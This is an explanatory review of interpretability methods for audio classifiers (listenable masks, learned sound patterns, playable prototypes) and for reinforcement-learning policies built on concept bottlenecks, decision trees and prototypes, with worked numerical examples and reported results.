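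### Playing back learned sound patterns

No standard set of sources covers everything a microphone in a street might record. Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, therefore let software learn the pieces from the training recordings. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a spectrogram X as a product of two tables that contain no negative numbers:

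X ≈ WH

Each column of W describes a sound pattern by its energy at each frequency. Each row of H specifies how strongly one pattern is active at each moment. Because the entries of both matrices are non-negative, patterns can only add to each other, as sounds do.

Suppose there are three frequencies and two patterns. A hum has energies of 3 (low), 1 (middle) and 0 (high), and an alarm has 0, 1 and 4. The hum is active at strength 2 throughout, and the alarm sounds at strength 3 in the second of three moments. The product WH is then:

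| Frequency | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Low | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At the middle frequency in moment 2, the hum contributes 2 and the alarm 3. To play back the alarm alone, the method multiplies the real recording's energy at each point by the alarm's share of the total, which is 3/5 here. If the recording has an energy of 6 at this point, the alarm gets 3.6.

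The method, usually called L2I, learns W first and then keeps it fixed. A second network, the interpreter, predicts H from activations in the classifier's hidden layers. It is trained mainly to rebuild the recording as WH and to reproduce the classifier's answer from H with a simple weighted sum. The weights in this sum determine which patterns the listener hears. Before summing, the interpreter averages each pattern's activity over time, and it learns how much each moment counts. If the second moment in the example counts for 60% of the average, then the hum's average activity is 2.0 and the alarm's is 1.8. If their weights for the class "alarm" are 0.1 and 0.8, they contribute 0.2 and 1.44 to the sum. Dividing both contributions by the larger one gives relevances of 0.14 and 1. The listener hears only the alarm if the threshold is 0.3, and both sounds if it is 0.1.

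Parekh and colleagues tested the method on ESC-50, the collection of 50 kinds of sound, with a dictionary of 100 patterns. When they removed every pattern with a relevance above 0.1, the probability of the predicted class fell by a median of 0.113. Removing the same number of random patterns lowered it by less than 0.0001. With a threshold of 0.9, which usually removes only the most relevant patterns, the drop was 0.002, so the classifier rarely depended on a single pattern. The interpreter's top answer matched the classifier's only 65.7% of the time. When the two differed, the interpreter's weights may not show what the classifier used.

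### Learning a mask from the hidden layers

Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, dropped the dictionary. In their method, L-MAC, a decoder network takes activations from the classifier's four deepest layers and outputs a mask M, which marks each point of the spectrogram as kept or removed. Training minimises

λ₁L(f(M ⊙ X), y) − λ₂L(f((1 − M) ⊙ X), y) + λ₃‖M‖₁

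Here f is the classifier, ⊙ is elementwise multiplication, and L is a loss that is small when the classifier assigns class y a high probability. The first term favors masks whose kept part still leads the classifier to predict y, the second favors masks whose removed part does not, and the third keeps the mask small. Because y is the class the classifier predicted, whether or not it is correct, the method can also explain mistakes.

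Many classifiers receive a compressed spectrogram that software can't turn back into sound. L-MAC therefore masks the full spectrogram, combines it with the phase of the original recording and converts the result to a waveform.

The researchers measured faithfulness in two ways. They gave the classifier only the kept part and checked whether its answer stayed the same, and they removed that part and measured how far the class score fell. The table gives results for ESC-50 recordings with speech added:

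| Explanation | Share of spectrogram kept | Same answer from kept part | Fall in score when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 100% | 100% | 0.35 |
| L-MAC | 5% | 83% | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM | 22% | 73% | 0.28 |
| L2I | 16% | 18% | 0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | under 1% | 25% | 0.11 |

Removing the 5% of the spectrogram that L-MAC selected lowered the score almost as much as removing everything. But the comparison favours L-MAC, because its training directly rewards what these tests measure, while Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients are not trained this way. In a separate check that supports L-MAC, the researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. L-MAC's masks changed, as they should, while Grad-CAM's stayed almost the same.

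Fifteen listeners rated explanations of mixed recordings on a scale from 0 to 100. L-MAC averaged 64.0 and L2I 50.8. A version of L-MAC with extra training to stay close to the original recording sounded better and scored 66.7, but it was less faithful. On the researchers' test mixtures, the classifier gave the same answer in only 70% of cases when given only the part of the recording this version kept, down from 81% for standard L-MAC.

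This is partly because listeners were asked how well the explanation matched the part of the recording associated with the predicted class. If a classifier recognises applause by the laughter around it, a faithful explanation will sound like laughter and get a low rating. Parekh and colleagues asked 15 people nearly the same question about street recordings, using only clips in which the predicted class was present and audible. Their listeners preferred L2I to SLIME for music, dogs and alert signals, but preferred SLIME for machinery impacts. Neither study tested whether listeners could discover why a classifier was wrong.

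L-MAC has at least two successors. L-MAC reuses the original phase, which leaves audible artifacts, so *LMAC-TD* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) adds a source separation network that outputs a waveform directly. In a study with 19 listeners, its explanations were rated higher than L-MAC's. On mixed recordings, the share of unchanged answers rose from 81% to 87%. But a version that computed its mask from the recording alone, without the classifier's hidden layers, still reached 82%. That version had learned from the classifier's answers during training, which was evidently enough to score well, so a high score doesn't prove that an explanation draws on what happened inside the classifier.

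The other successor, *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (2024), works with classifiers such as CLAP that compare a recording with a written prompt. For a recording of a cat, its mask marked relevant parts when the prompt matched and was nearly empty when the prompt was unrelated. A Grad-CAM variant gave much the same map for both prompts.

### What masking tests measure

A recording with most of its sound removed may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Parekh and colleagues warn that removal can leave artifacts with unpredictable effects on the output. Replacing the removed part with silence doesn't avoid the problem, because the classifier responds to silence too. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026), García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues masked 1,100 clips completely and gave them to three classifiers with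 527 classes. When they filled the masked area with zeros, two classifiers predicted "silence" and the third predicted "music". Filling it with noise led to predictions such as "white noise" and "static", and filling it with a steady average level led to "mains hum", "buzzer" or "sine wave".

They then partially masked each clip 9,600 times. If masking only weakened the evidence, the 527 scores should move along a straight line from their values for the original clip to their values for the fully masked one. Instead, between 41% and 77% of the movement, depending on the classifier and the fill, was perpendicular to this line. Masking half of a dog's bark can therefore raise the scores of classes that have nothing to do with dogs or silence, and a test that tracks only the "dog" score will miss this. One classifier was trained on data with blanked-out stretches. With zeros as the fill, the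 size of its perpendicular movement varied only about half as much within a clip as in an otherwise identical network (7.5 against 14.6).

*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that does not rely on removing sound. It uses recordings in which the position of the target sound is known, such as the word "little" in a sentence or kicks in a drum sequence. The test divides each recording into 100-millisecond segments and checks whether the explanation ranks segments inside the target above those outside it. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 a random one. For the word "little", every method scored close to 1.

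On the drum sequences, SHAP, a common method related to LIME, did best of the methods when the researchers masked the top segments and measured the fall in the score, but worst when they compared its ranking with the known positions of the kicks. The position test has its own weakness, since a network may need only part of a sound. But when the researchers counted only the first quarter of a second of each kick, the methods stayed in the same order and the best one scored close to 1.

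Removal tests are still used where nobody knows the right answer. *Listening with Attention* (2026) adds and removes stretches of speech to test explanations of speech recognition, but calls the results proxy evidence and lists the lack of a user study as a limitation.

Another recent approach makes the decision depend on the sound the listener hears. Shoda, Louhi Kasahara and colleagues (2026), in *AnomSep*, point out that a classifier may not give the same answer when the explanation from L2I or L-MAC is used as its input. Their system detects unusual sounds, such as breaking glass in an airport, by splitting a recording into normal and unusual sound. It starts with a dictionary of normal sound patterns and treats whatever it can't rebuild from them as unusual. A neural network then corrects the split, for example by moving an airport announcement back to the normal side. The alarm depends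 only on the average energy of the unusual part, which is the part security staff would hear.

In tests with artificial mixtures from three kinds of places, AnomSep was right 89% to 92% of the time. The best detector without a listenable output reached 90% to 92%, and the dictionary alone reached 63% to 67%. The played sound fully determines the score, but it doesn't explain why the neural network classed that sound as unusual. The design is also better suited to a detector that measures the amount of unusual sound than to a classifier that chooses among 50 classes.

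### From played segments to words

Listening to explanations one at a time is a slow way to find a fault that affects a whole class. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes automated the search in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (September 2026). Their pipeline uses the best method from the 2025 benchmark to find the decisive segments of each clip, keeps the top 10% and silences the rest. Six audio-language models then describe what remains. For each of these models, a text-only language model reads its descriptions of 30 clips per class and proposes five concepts that recur in the class and are absent from the others. A concept counts as valid if it comes from the descriptions of at least three of the six models.

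To test the pipeline, the researchers planted shortcuts in the training data for five target classes, pairing each class with a sound that often accompanies it, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on data in which every clip of the target class also contained the paired sound, and another on data in which none did. They then tested the first classifier on clips of the target class with and without the paired sound. If its performance fell significantly without that sound, it had learned the shortcut. The measure in the table averages performance on the target class and on all other clips, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

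| Class and planted sound | Planted sound present | Planted sound absent | Concepts found (models in agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | laughter (5), applause (4) |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | male speech (5), car engine (4) |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | speaking (4), water splashing (3) |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | bird chirping (4), continuous sound (3) |
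| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | dog barking (6), sneezing (4), grunting (4), whimpering (4) |

Four classifiers had learned their shortcut, and the pipeline clearly identified three of these shortcuts. It described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound". Only one of the six models, Audio Flamingo Next, output "wind", so the vote meant to filter out errors removed the right answer. The dog classifier had not learned to rely on clocks, and no clock appeared among its concepts.

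Some of the names were wrong. In one of the classifiers without a planted shortcut, the pipeline described applause as an "explosion". It also described a small dog's high-pitched cry as "sneezing". The name "beep" was a by-product of the method, because half of the applause clips contained music, and music cut short by silence can sound like a beep.

The concepts found for the classifier trained without laughter did not include laughter. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the clips in that dataset contained no laughter to describe. A stricter test would be to explain that classifier's decisions on clips that do contain laughter. The pipeline selects moments, so if people laugh and clap at once, the descriptions may mention both sounds even if the classifier uses only one. The dog and clock pair partly addresses this, since the training clips contained clocks that the pipeline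 did not name, but the audio-language models may have missed a quiet tick.

### Whether a played-back sound is a concept

Many recordings can share a concept, but a played-back segment is a single sound with many properties. In an example from the 2025 benchmark, the explanation of one "happy" sentence for a speech emotion classifier picked out the word "great" and, to a lesser degree, "right", "fully approve" and "wonderful". A listener can't tell from hearing these words whether the classifier used their meaning, the speaker's rising pitch or the loudness. The same problem arises with the woman's voice in the song tagged "female vocalist". Haunschmid and colleagues took such examples as reason to be confident that the network had learned the right concept, but the playback shows only that the evidence was somewhere in the vocals.

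The methods differ in how much interpretation they leave to the listener. The pieces in audioLIME have broad names from the start. L2I's patterns have no names, but the same pattern can recur in thousands of recordings, so a person could listen to many examples and name it. L-MAC draws a new mask for every recording, and nothing links one mask to the next. Systems with playable prototypes give the listener a stored sound for comparison. The captioning pipeline describes in words what many segments have in common, and a person can refine the description by listening to them. For example, someone who plays the bird clips described as "continuous sound" can replace those words with "wind".

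A concept's name, whoever supplies it, is a guess about what the classifier used until someone changes the named property and reruns the classifier. Becker and colleagues did this with a network that classified speakers as male or female. Their heat maps suggested that it relied on the pitch of the voice and the spacing of its overtones. They stretched or compressed the frequency axis so that men's recordings matched women's on both properties, and vice versa. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 20.3%, so the network now assigned about 80% of the recordings to the opposite sex.

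## Building control policies from concepts chosen in advance

A policy has no class score, so the TCAV formula doesn't apply to it directly. One alternative is to build the named concepts into the policy as a concept bottleneck.

Take DoorKey, a small grid game in which an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The first part of the network, g, turns a picture of the grid into 12 concepts, such as the key's position and whether the door is open. The second part, f, chooses a move from those concepts alone. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, write the policy as

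π(s) = f(g(s))

where s is the state the agent observes. The usual training is the joint kind that Koh and colleagues used for birds, with reward in place of the class label. It minimises

L = L_RL + λL_C

where L_RL falls as the policy earns more reward and L_C is the error on the concepts.

A policy differs from a bird classifier mainly in that it produces its own training data by acting, whereas the classifier learns from a fixed set of photographs. An untrained agent in DoorKey wanders and rarely opens the door, so labels from its first attempts would include few examples of an open door. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that nobody has labelled.

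### Labels in simulation and on robots

Concept labels take almost no effort to get in a simulator. The program already stores every position, speed and contact to compute the next moment, so it can output the true concepts at every step. A real robot has no such record, so someone has to add sensors or label camera images, and some concepts, such as "about to slip", may be hard to judge from a single image.

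Joint training needs many labels. When Ye and colleagues ran an earlier method of this kind on five games, it used between 1 and 15 million labelled screens per game. Their method, LICORICE, needs far fewer. It runs the current policy and keeps a random selection of screens, because consecutive screens are nearly identical. Several models trained on the labels collected so far then predict the concepts on each screen, and LICORICE requests labels for the screens where they disagree most. If three of five models predict "door open" and two predict "door closed", the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. LICORICE then trains g on the enlarged set, freezes g, trains f by reinforcement learning, and repeats the process with the improved policy.

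| Game | Labelled screens, joint training | Labelled screens, LICORICE | Reward with GPT-4o as labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole, from images) | 4 million | 500 | under 25% |
| DoorKey | 4 million | 300 | 83% |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 1 million | 300 | 88% |
| Boxing | 15 million | 3,000 | under 25% |
| Pong | 10 million | 5,000 | under 25% |

At ten seconds per screen, labelling for DoorKey would take a person about 11,000 hours with joint training and 50 minutes with LICORICE. With correct labels, both methods earned nearly 100% of the maximum reward in all five games. Collecting labels over repeated rounds increased the reward in some games. In CartPole, a version of LICORICE that collected all its labels in one round earned only 53% of the maximum.

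The last column of the table shows the results when GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, replaced the human labeller. It did reasonably well on simple grids but poorly where concepts were exact coordinates or speeds. Newer models may do better. *CDE* (2025) handles unreliable labels differently. It treats the labels from a vision-language model as noisy training signals instead of feeding them straight into the policy. Its concepts are segmentation masks, which mark an object's pixels.

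Robot manipulation uses a larger set of concepts. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) adds a concept bottleneck to a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change. On LIBERO-90, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the model predicted concepts such as "wine glass present" and "grasped" with an average accuracy of 91.9%.

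Some robot policies learn to predict concepts without using those predictions to choose movements. In *HiMaCon* (2025), the policy computes a shared internal representation, from which one branch predicts the concepts and another predicts the movement. Predicting the concepts provides extra training for the shared representation. Because the movement branch doesn't use the concept predictions, a correct prediction doesn't show that the robot moved because of that concept, whereas in a true bottleneck it would.

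### Choosing and correcting the concepts

A bottleneck policy can't respond to differences that its concepts don't capture. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) illustrates this with an agent on a ring of four positions. At each step the agent can move left, move right or stay, and it gets a reward of 1 whenever it acts from position 1 or 3. If its only concept is "the position is even", it can learn to stay on odd positions and leave even ones, which is the best possible behaviour. If its only concept is "the position is divisible by 3", it has to treat positions 1, 2 and 4 alike. The best it can do is keep moving until it reaches position 3, so it leaves position 1 when it should stay. The average total reward, with later rewards counting for less, falls from 9.5 to 9.1.

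To choose concepts automatically, the researchers measure how costly it is to confuse two states:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Their algorithm picks the concepts that best separate pairs of states with a large D. They also prove that the policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest D between states with identical concepts and γ is the weight given to a reward one step later. This bound is very loose. In the ring example with γ = 0.9, it allows a loss of 380 for the worse concept, but the actual loss never exceeds 0.9.

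The number of concepts and the accuracy of their predictions both limit the reward. On a scale from 0 to 100, CartPole policies with two concepts scored at most 38, and policies whose concept predictions were 85% accurate scored at most 43. Policies with three concepts and 95% accuracy scored 77. In Pong and in a simulator of insulin dosing, even 95% accuracy was not enough for a near-optimal score. An average accuracy of 91.9% on a robot arm might therefore be too low for some tasks, particularly since errors can build up in a closed loop.

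A person can also correct a concept while the policy runs. Ye and colleagues added random errors to the predicted concepts, which lowered the reward considerably. Restoring the true values one concept at a time raised the reward again. In DoorKey, correcting only "door open" changed the agent's next move.

Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, used such edits to find out how agents in a team depend on each other. If an agent performs worse when the experimenter overwrites its concepts about a teammate, the two are coordinating. In a team game with flags, Grupen identified one agent as the defender because only edits to its concepts about an attacking opponent and its own flag lowered its performance.

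### Objects, relations and a readable rule

Concepts make the input to f readable, but if f is a neural network, the step from concepts to action remains opaque. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, address this with successive concept bottleneck agents, or SCoBots, which decide in three stages:

1. The agent lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as type, position, size and colour.
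2. Fixed formulas turn these properties into relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree chooses the action by comparing relations with thresholds.

Reinforcement learning can't easily train a decision tree, so the researchers first train a small network on the relations and then fit a tree that imitates it. A person can follow the resulting rules. In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right when the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

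The researchers compared these agents with a standard deep network on nine Atari games. For the "guided" agents, a person removed concepts that seemed irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | Deep network | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 | 4 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
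| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

In these results, the bottleneck lowers scores little or not at all. But the SCoBots received nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory, while the deep network worked from pixels. The deep network's scores also depend heavily on the version of the games. On an older version with different settings, the same algorithm reached 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix.

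The researchers also trained network-based agents with 5% of objects undetected and the positions of the rest off by a few pixels. Only the results for Kangaroo became noticeably worse. Detecting objects with a real camera in a cluttered kitchen would be a harder test.

The most useful result came from Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. An unguided agent played well, but its tree relied on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The researchers found that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a short delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 0.99, so the agent had learned a shortcut that let it play well by tracking the paddle instead of the ball.

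To confirm this, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The scores of both the SCoBot and the deep network fell to the level of random play. Heat maps had not revealed the problem because they marked both paddles and the ball, which seemed reasonable things to watch. After the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the SCoBot, it could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent.

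In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but the agents learned to punch monkeys on the bottom floor because that earns more points. The researchers added a reward based on the concept "distance to the young kangaroo", and the guided agent then completed the level every time. They could define this reward because the relevant objects were already on the agent's list. The method has no concept for the layout of a maze, which an agent would need in a game like Ms. Pac-Man.

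Explicit relations matter more for the tree than for a neural network. When the researchers removed the relations and kept only the object properties, the trees became worse in six of the nine games. Agents with a neural network in the last stage became noticeably worse in only one game, because a network can compute a distance from two positions.

### Leakage

A bottleneck can pass on information that its labels don't name, a problem known as leakage. If the score for "door open" can take any value between 0 and 1, joint training could produce a network that outputs 0.90 for an open door when the goal is on the left and 0.99 when it is on the right. Both scores count as "open", so the concept loss stays low, but f can use the difference to find the goal. A person who checks the concepts would find them all correct and miss that the policy also uses this score to locate the goal.

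One way to limit the extra information in concept scores is to keep the reward from shaping them. LICORICE does this by freezing the concept predictor g while it trains the policy f, although Ye and colleagues chose this design to reduce the number of labels needed. Freezing g prevents the reward from training it to hide information in the scores. However, the scores may still vary with, say, the agent's distance from the door, and f can learn to use that variation.

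Another remedy is to limit how much information the concepts can carry. The policies of Raman and colleagues accept only yes-or-no concepts, so ten concepts can distinguish at most 1,024 situations. *Prism* (2026) goes further by sorting a trained game-playing network's activations into clusters and training a new policy that receives only the number of the current cluster. With 64 clusters, for example, the new policy would receive at most six bits at each step. Forming the clusters requires no human labels, but a person then has to work out what each one means.

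A third option is to carry the unnamed information in a separate channel. Delfosse and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Zabounidis and colleagues in which an optional "residual" layer passes additional information to the part that selects the action. The concept scores are then less likely to encode that information, but the concepts no longer fully determine the action. Delfosse and colleagues left this channel out to keep their agents understandable. The relations in their agents come from fixed formulas, which can't learn to encode anything extra.

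A high reward doesn't show that the concepts are accurate. In Pong, Ye and colleagues needed more labels to bring the concept error below 25% than to reach a high reward. This difference could be a sign of leakage, but it could also arise because Pong's concepts have hundreds of possible values, and a position that is off by one pixel counts as an error even though it hardly affects play.

Accurate concepts can also carry information that their names don't describe. For example, the position of the opponent's paddle was accurate and correctly labelled, but the agent used it as a substitute for the position of the ball. Freezing g or rounding its scores would not have prevented this.

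### Reading a running body

Walking and running are harder to describe with a list of objects, so researchers have instead taken networks that already control a body and tried to express the networks' computations as readable rules.

In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) did this for single neurons. One of their test cases was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged body that runs in a vertical plane. The policy receives 17 measurements, mostly joint angles and speeds, and controls six joints. The researchers tried several kinds of small network and looked most closely at a sparsely connected one with ten neurons in the layer they studied.

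They recorded 100 runs and fitted a decision tree to each neuron, which predicts the neuron's activity from the body's measurements. A tree could ask at most three questions in a row, and each final branch had to cover at least 10% of the data. A path through the tree is a short list of conditions, for example:

vertical speed of the front tip ≤ −1.959 and angle of the back shin ≤ −0.256

This example comes from a larger network that the researchers also tested on HalfCheetah. In the small network, neuron 7 followed the phases of the gait. Its tree used the angle of the back thigh and the speed of the front shin to separate the ground phase from the air phase. Neuron 3 was most active when the body was about to lose its balance because a foot touched down too early or the body was flipping forward.

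The rewards fit these descriptions. The reward at each step reflects how far the body moves forward. In the step after neuron 3 signalled an early touchdown, the average reward was 5.4, compared with 6.2 at other times. After a signal for a forward flip, the reward was higher at first (7.1 against 5.4) because the flip throws the body forward. Three steps later, it was lower (5.0 against 6.7).

To use the trees on a running robot, the researchers also tried to infer the conditions from a neuron's activity. This was much less reliable, with only 59% of the inferred conditions, on average, true of the body at that moment. The trees also describe only when a neuron is active, not whether it affects the movement.

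The researchers tested this second point on a simulated car that steered from camera images. They used the trees to guess which of eight neurons the policy could do without. Two neurons mostly tracked the car's speed, and for a third the tree found no pattern. The car still completed at least 97% of its route when the researchers removed any one of these three, but only 3% to 29% when they removed any one of the other five.

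People found the rules only moderately helpful. In a small study, participants saw the car's camera image and the rules, then picked the policy's next steering angle from two options or answered that they didn't know. They chose correctly 65% of the time for the sparse network and 60% for the others.

The approach also becomes harder to use as networks grow. The larger network had 128 neurons to explain, and the researchers noted that the number of possible rules increased drastically. An alternative for large robot policies is to look for features that combine many neurons.

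### Four gaits in readable form

Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, replaced the whole network. They trained neural policies for a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, to walk, trot, pace and bound. They then trained three kinds of simpler model to imitate each policy. The first, boosted trees, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The second is an additive model:

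y = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the target angle for one joint, and β₀ is a constant. Each fᵢ is a learned curve showing how one measurement raises or lowers the target, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of measurements. An engineer can plot every term. The third kind is an ordinary formula that a search program assembles from operations such as addition, multiplication and sine.

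Imitation is difficult in a closed loop because a model trained only on the expert's own runs has no examples of what happens after a mistake. A small error can lead to a posture that was not in its training data. Acero and Li therefore let the expert and the imitator take turns controlling the robot and recorded what the expert would have done at every step. The expert controlled every step at first and only every eighth step by the end. Ten minutes of simulated movement per gait was enough, compared with 205 hours to train each expert.

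The table shows how closely the models matched the expert's actions on data they had not trained on, where 1 would be a perfect match (R²):

| Model | Walk | Trot | Pace | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Additive model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Formula | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The first two kinds of model kept the robot moving on their own for the full length of each test. They earned 2% to 7% more reward than the expert in trotting, pacing and bounding, and the boosted trees earned over 10% more in walking. The formulas, which were the most compact description of the gait, failed after a couple of gait cycles on their own and worked only when the expert regularly took over.

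The successful models can be understood in terms of the robot's measurements rather than everyday words. The most important inputs were usually the previous commands to the joints. Others included joint angles and speeds, the height of a foot, and the current stage of the gait, as tracked by a small program that the researchers had used to define the reward. In the trotting model, for example, one term for the front left hip depends on the hind right thigh. An engineer can check precisely that this term is close to zero unless the thigh's last command and its current angle have opposite signs, but the term has no obvious name.

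The explanation also depends on the choice of model. The boosted trees and the additive model imitated the same expert almost equally well, but they ranked the inputs differently. A ranking therefore describes the imitator, and the original network may rely on different inputs. This matters less if the readable model replaces the network on the robot, because that model's terms then determine the movement.

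Even then, the explanation for why the robot stumbled will be a list of angles, speeds and earlier commands. In the HalfCheetah study, researchers came up with terms such as "early touchdown" and "forward flip" by matching the rules to the movements they saw. Prototype-based gait policies show a stored example of a similar moment instead of inequalities.

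## Prototypes: stored sounds and stored states

Prototypes are attractive for sound and movement because many of the patterns have no everyday name, and a prototype doesn't need one. If a network's answer is explained by playing a stored bird call, the listener only has to recognise the call. An engineer can likewise recognise a robot's posture without having a word for it.

### From distance to vote

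Ragodos, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoX*, use prototypes to explain agents that play video games. Their network turns the current screen into an activation z and measures its distance from the activation p of each stored screen. It then converts the distance into a similarity:

similarity = e^(−β‖z − p‖)

The constant β is 0.05. An identical screen has a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as the distance grows. Each prototype then raises or lowers the score of every action by its similarity times a learned weight.

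Suppose that Mario, the hero of a platform game, is standing in front of a pipe, and that the network has three prototypes:

| Prototype | Distance | Similarity | Weight for "jump" | Weight for "run" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping over a pipe | 5 | 0.78 | 10 | −3 |
| Jumping over a hole | 12 | 0.55 | 8 | −2 |
| Running on clear ground | 30 | 0.22 | −4 | 12 |

The votes for jumping add up to 0.78 × 10 + 0.55 × 8 − 0.22 × 4 = 11.3. The votes for running add up to −0.78 × 3 − 0.55 × 2 + 0.22 × 12 = −0.8, so the network predicts a jump. The explanation is that this screen resembles two earlier ones on which the agent jumped. Anyone can check the votes by hand, but the distances are harder to check because they depend on which features the encoder, the part of the network that computes z, emphasizes.

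### Stored sounds

*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for Automatic Sound Classification* (Zinemanas et al., 2021) introduced APNet, the first prototype network for audio. APNet compresses a spectrogram and compares the result with its prototypes, using a similarity measure that depends on frequency. It also learns to reverse the compression, so it can turn a prototype back into a spectrogram. On city noises, musical instruments and spoken commands, it did about as well as the best black-box networks. Removing redundant prototypes made the network smaller without reducing its accuracy.

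APNet works less well when a class has no typical sound. Sirens sound much alike, but a recording of a park may contain children, traffic or almost nothing. *Acoustic Scene Classification with Interpretable Deep Neural Networks* reports that APNet was much less accurate on recordings of urban places than on the original datasets, and that adding prototypes helped little.

Some networks can't turn a prototype back into a spectrogram. In *Prototype Learning for Interpretable Respiratory Sound Analysis*, Ren, Nguyen and Nejdl (2022) trained such a network to detect crackles and wheezes, using breathing recordings from 126 people. They show each prototype as the real breath whose activation is closest to it. The official score for this dataset averages the share of abnormal breaths and the share of normal breaths that a network classifies correctly. Their best version scored 50.4%, against 49.6%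 for a similar network without prototypes. However, it correctly classified only 27.8% of the abnormal breaths, compared with 39.4% for the network without prototypes. The researchers matched the stored breaths to textbook descriptions themselves and did not test them with physicians.

*A Model You Can Hear* (2022) makes each prototype a sound from the start. The prototype for a class is a single spectrum, a list of energies at different frequencies. For each recording, small networks adjust the prototype's loudness and pitch and filter it to match the recording as closely as possible. The model then picks the class whose adjusted prototype has the smallest error.

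Suppose there are four frequency bands, from low to high. The violin prototype is (4, 2, 1, 0), the flute prototype is (5, 0, 0, 0), and the recording is (0, 8, 4, 2). Moving the violin prototype up one band and doubling its loudness gives (0, 8, 4, 2), which matches the recording exactly. Changing the flute prototype's pitch and loudness gives at best (0, 8, 0, 0), which leaves a squared error of 4² + 2² = 20. The classifier therefore labels the recording "violin", and a person can listen to the prototype, the adjusted prototype and the recording.

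The model reached state-of-the-art results in identifying speakers and instruments. These tasks suit it because a single spectrum can capture the tone of a voice or an instrument, though not a pattern in time such as a trill. The permitted changes also have to stay modest, because with a flexible enough filter the flute could match the violin recording, and a small error would no longer mean that the two sounds are alike.

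### Prototypes for 9,734 bird species

Forest recordings often contain several birds at once, so a prototype that stores a whole recording doesn't show which bird it stands for. *AudioProtoPNet* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2024) therefore adapts ProtoPNet, the image network that compares patches, to spectrograms of bird sounds.

They first trained an ordinary image network, ConvNeXt, on five-second clips of 9,734 species. They then froze it, removed its last layer and trained five prototypes per species in its place. The network compares each prototype p with the activation z at every position in the spectrogram and, like ProtoPNet, keeps only the best match:

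s = max over positions of (p · z) ÷ (‖p‖ ‖z‖)

This is the cosine similarity of p and z. A weighted sum of the five similarities for a species gives a confidence between 0 and 1. Because no weight can be negative, a matching sound can only raise the confidence for its species. Each species gets its own confidence, so the network can detect a robin and a grosbeak in the same clip.

The researchers tested the network on seven datasets of field recordings, including ones from the Amazon and Hawaii. They compared it with the original ConvNeXt and with Perch, a leading bird classifier at the time. In the table, ranking accuracy (AUROC) is the probability that a clip containing a species scores higher for that species than a clip without it. Mean precision (cmAP) penalizes false alarms near the top of the ranking more heavily.

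| Network | Ranking accuracy | Mean precision | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioProtoPNet | 0.90 | 0.42 | 62% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.84 | 0.38 | 56% |
| Perch | 0.84 | 0.36 | 61% |

The prototypes therefore did not reduce accuracy, but they may not explain the improvement. ConvNeXt averages its activations over the whole spectrogram before classifying, while AudioProtoPNet compares its prototypes with each position and uses the best match, which helps with a short call in a long clip. AudioProtoPNet also has about 40 million more parameters. One prototype per species was enough for a ranking accuracy of 0.88, and using ten or twenty instead of five did not change the averages.

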